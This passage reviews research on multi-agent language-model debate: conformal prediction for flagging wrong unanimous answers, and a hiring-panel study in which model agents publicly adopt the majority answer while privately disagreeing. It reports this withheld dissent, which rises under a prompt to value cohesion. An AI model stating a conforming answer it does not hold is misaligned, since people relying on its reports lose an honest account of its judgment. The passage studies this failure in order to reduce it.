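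Each model gives a probability for every option, and a program averages the three. The method then needs a set of questions with known answers, for which Wang and colleagues used half of those in each subject. For each of these questions, they calculated how far the average probability of the right option fell short of 1. They set *q* so that about 95% of the shortfalls were no larger than *q*. For a new question:

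answer set = every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *q*

The system uses a form of *conformal prediction* to produce a set of possible answers. If the set contains one option, the system acts on it. If it contains several, a person chooses among them, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole question. The set is guaranteed to contain the right option at least 95% of the time on average, provided that the new questions resemble those used for calibration and the number of debate rounds is fixed in advance. This guarantee covers all sets taken together, so fewer than 95% of the single-option sets may be right.

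The threshold shows how far the stated probabilities can be trusted. In maths, an option needed an average probability of 26% to enter the set after the final round. In law, 0.3% was enough, because the models often assigned the right answer a probability near zero. The average set in law contained 6.9 of the ten options.

The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Including questions on which they agreed from the start, they made 586 unanimous errors. The table shows how many unanimous answers the method would have sent to a person because the set contained more than one option.

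| Subject | Wrong unanimous answers flagged | Right unanimous answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | 11.4% of 35 | 0.6% of 631 |
| Physics | 70.7% of 58 | 8.4% of 570 |
| Health | 88.1% of 67 | 69.3% of 335 |
| Law | 97.5% of 162 | 95.9% of 344 |
| All eight subjects | 81.9% of 586 | 31.9% of 3,434 |

In total, the method flagged about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones. About 96% of the unanimous answers it did not flag were right, compared with 85% of all unanimous answers. It was most selective in physics, but in law it sent nearly every answer to a person, which is safe but saves little work.

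These flags help when all the models agree, a case that Minority Sentinel cannot handle, though they don't restore a minority answer. The stated probabilities can still show some doubt after every model has chosen the same option.

### Methods that need no labelled examples

Wang and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule, which flags an answer when its average probability is below 95%. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors and flagged only 26.8% of the right answers. It needs no labelled questions, so it seems the better choice for warnings alone. The guarantee and the list of plausible options given to a person do require labelled questions.

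Yang and colleagues' auditor also works with an unmodified model. But they credit part of their results to training the auditor on cases where the correct branch is known, so an auditor that relies on prompts alone may do less well.

Another approach is to ask models to state their disagreement openly. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated hiring panel of five copies of a model. All the panellists read a briefing that favoured the weaker candidate. Each also had private notes, and the five panellists' combined notes favoured the stronger candidate. In each of three rounds, each panellist made a public recommendation and could share one note. A separate prompt asked what it would recommend if nobody else could see the answer.

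Mansuri and colleagues first worked out mathematically when a right minority should grow. An agent *withholds* its dissent when its private answer differs from the majority's but it publicly states the majority's answer. Let *w* be how often this happens, and *i* how often an agent that withholds also adopts the majority's answer in private. Let *n* be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. When almost the whole group is wrong, the right minority grows if:

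(1 − *w*)*n* > *wi*, which means *w* < *n*/(*n* + *i*)

For example, when *n* is 0.6 and *i* is 0.5, the group can recover only if agents withhold dissent less than about 55% of the time.

The researchers tested different versions of one instruction on nine models. The honest version told panellists that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". Another version told them to value cohesion and defer to the emerging consensus. Models withheld less dissent under the honest version and more under the cohesive one. Groups tended to gain less from discussion the further their rate of withholding rose above the group's critical rate.

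To test whether withholding caused this, they had a program rewrite the public answers of four models. When the program replaced every answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When it published the private answers instead, only GPT-4o mini gained more from discussion. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so publishing the private ones changed little.

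The measure of withholding also includes cases in which an agent changed both its private and public answers, perhaps because a new note had persuaded it. Most cases in the reasoning models were of this kind, so "withheld dissent" describes them poorly. Ni and Zou likewise found that models that had given in represented the premise behind the group's answer as well as their own.

The hiring task is also designed to favour dissent. In 90 of the 120 cases, too few panellists had enough evidence for the first majority to be right. The results therefore don't show how much the honest instruction would harm a group that starts out right. The instruction's advantage over a prompt to stand firm is that it tells agents to share information with others, who can still change their minds.

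The relation between withholding and gains also appeared on two of three other tests. It was unclear on the third, where agents had to combine facts from separate documents, but groups still gained from discussion there even though the formula predicted no recovery. Across the tests, groups recovered from wrong majorities more often than the formula predicted, and they did so when private evidence reached the group. Sharing evidence may therefore matter more than stating a dissenting answer.

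Turning off reasoning increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested on the hiring task. Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning first helped on questions with derivable answers, but most panellists in the hiring task could not derive the right choice from their own notes. Careful reasoning from this incomplete evidence would lead them to the weaker candidate. The reasoning models also tended to share notes that supported their own choice.

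Another omission in ordinary debate, according to *Beyond Answer Sharing* (October 2026), is that nobody asks a model to inspect a particular peer's response, find the error and explain how it affects the conclusion. The paper's proposed system, TrueMAD, directs models to engage with specific peers in this way.

Hussain and Nielbo recommend that, where the task allows it, each model work out its own answer before seeing any others. They expect checking against a search or tool result to help more, because the check would not depend on the model's own reasoning, but they have not tested this. Shu used such a check, an outside vote based on running part of a program's tests, and it helped only before the debate.
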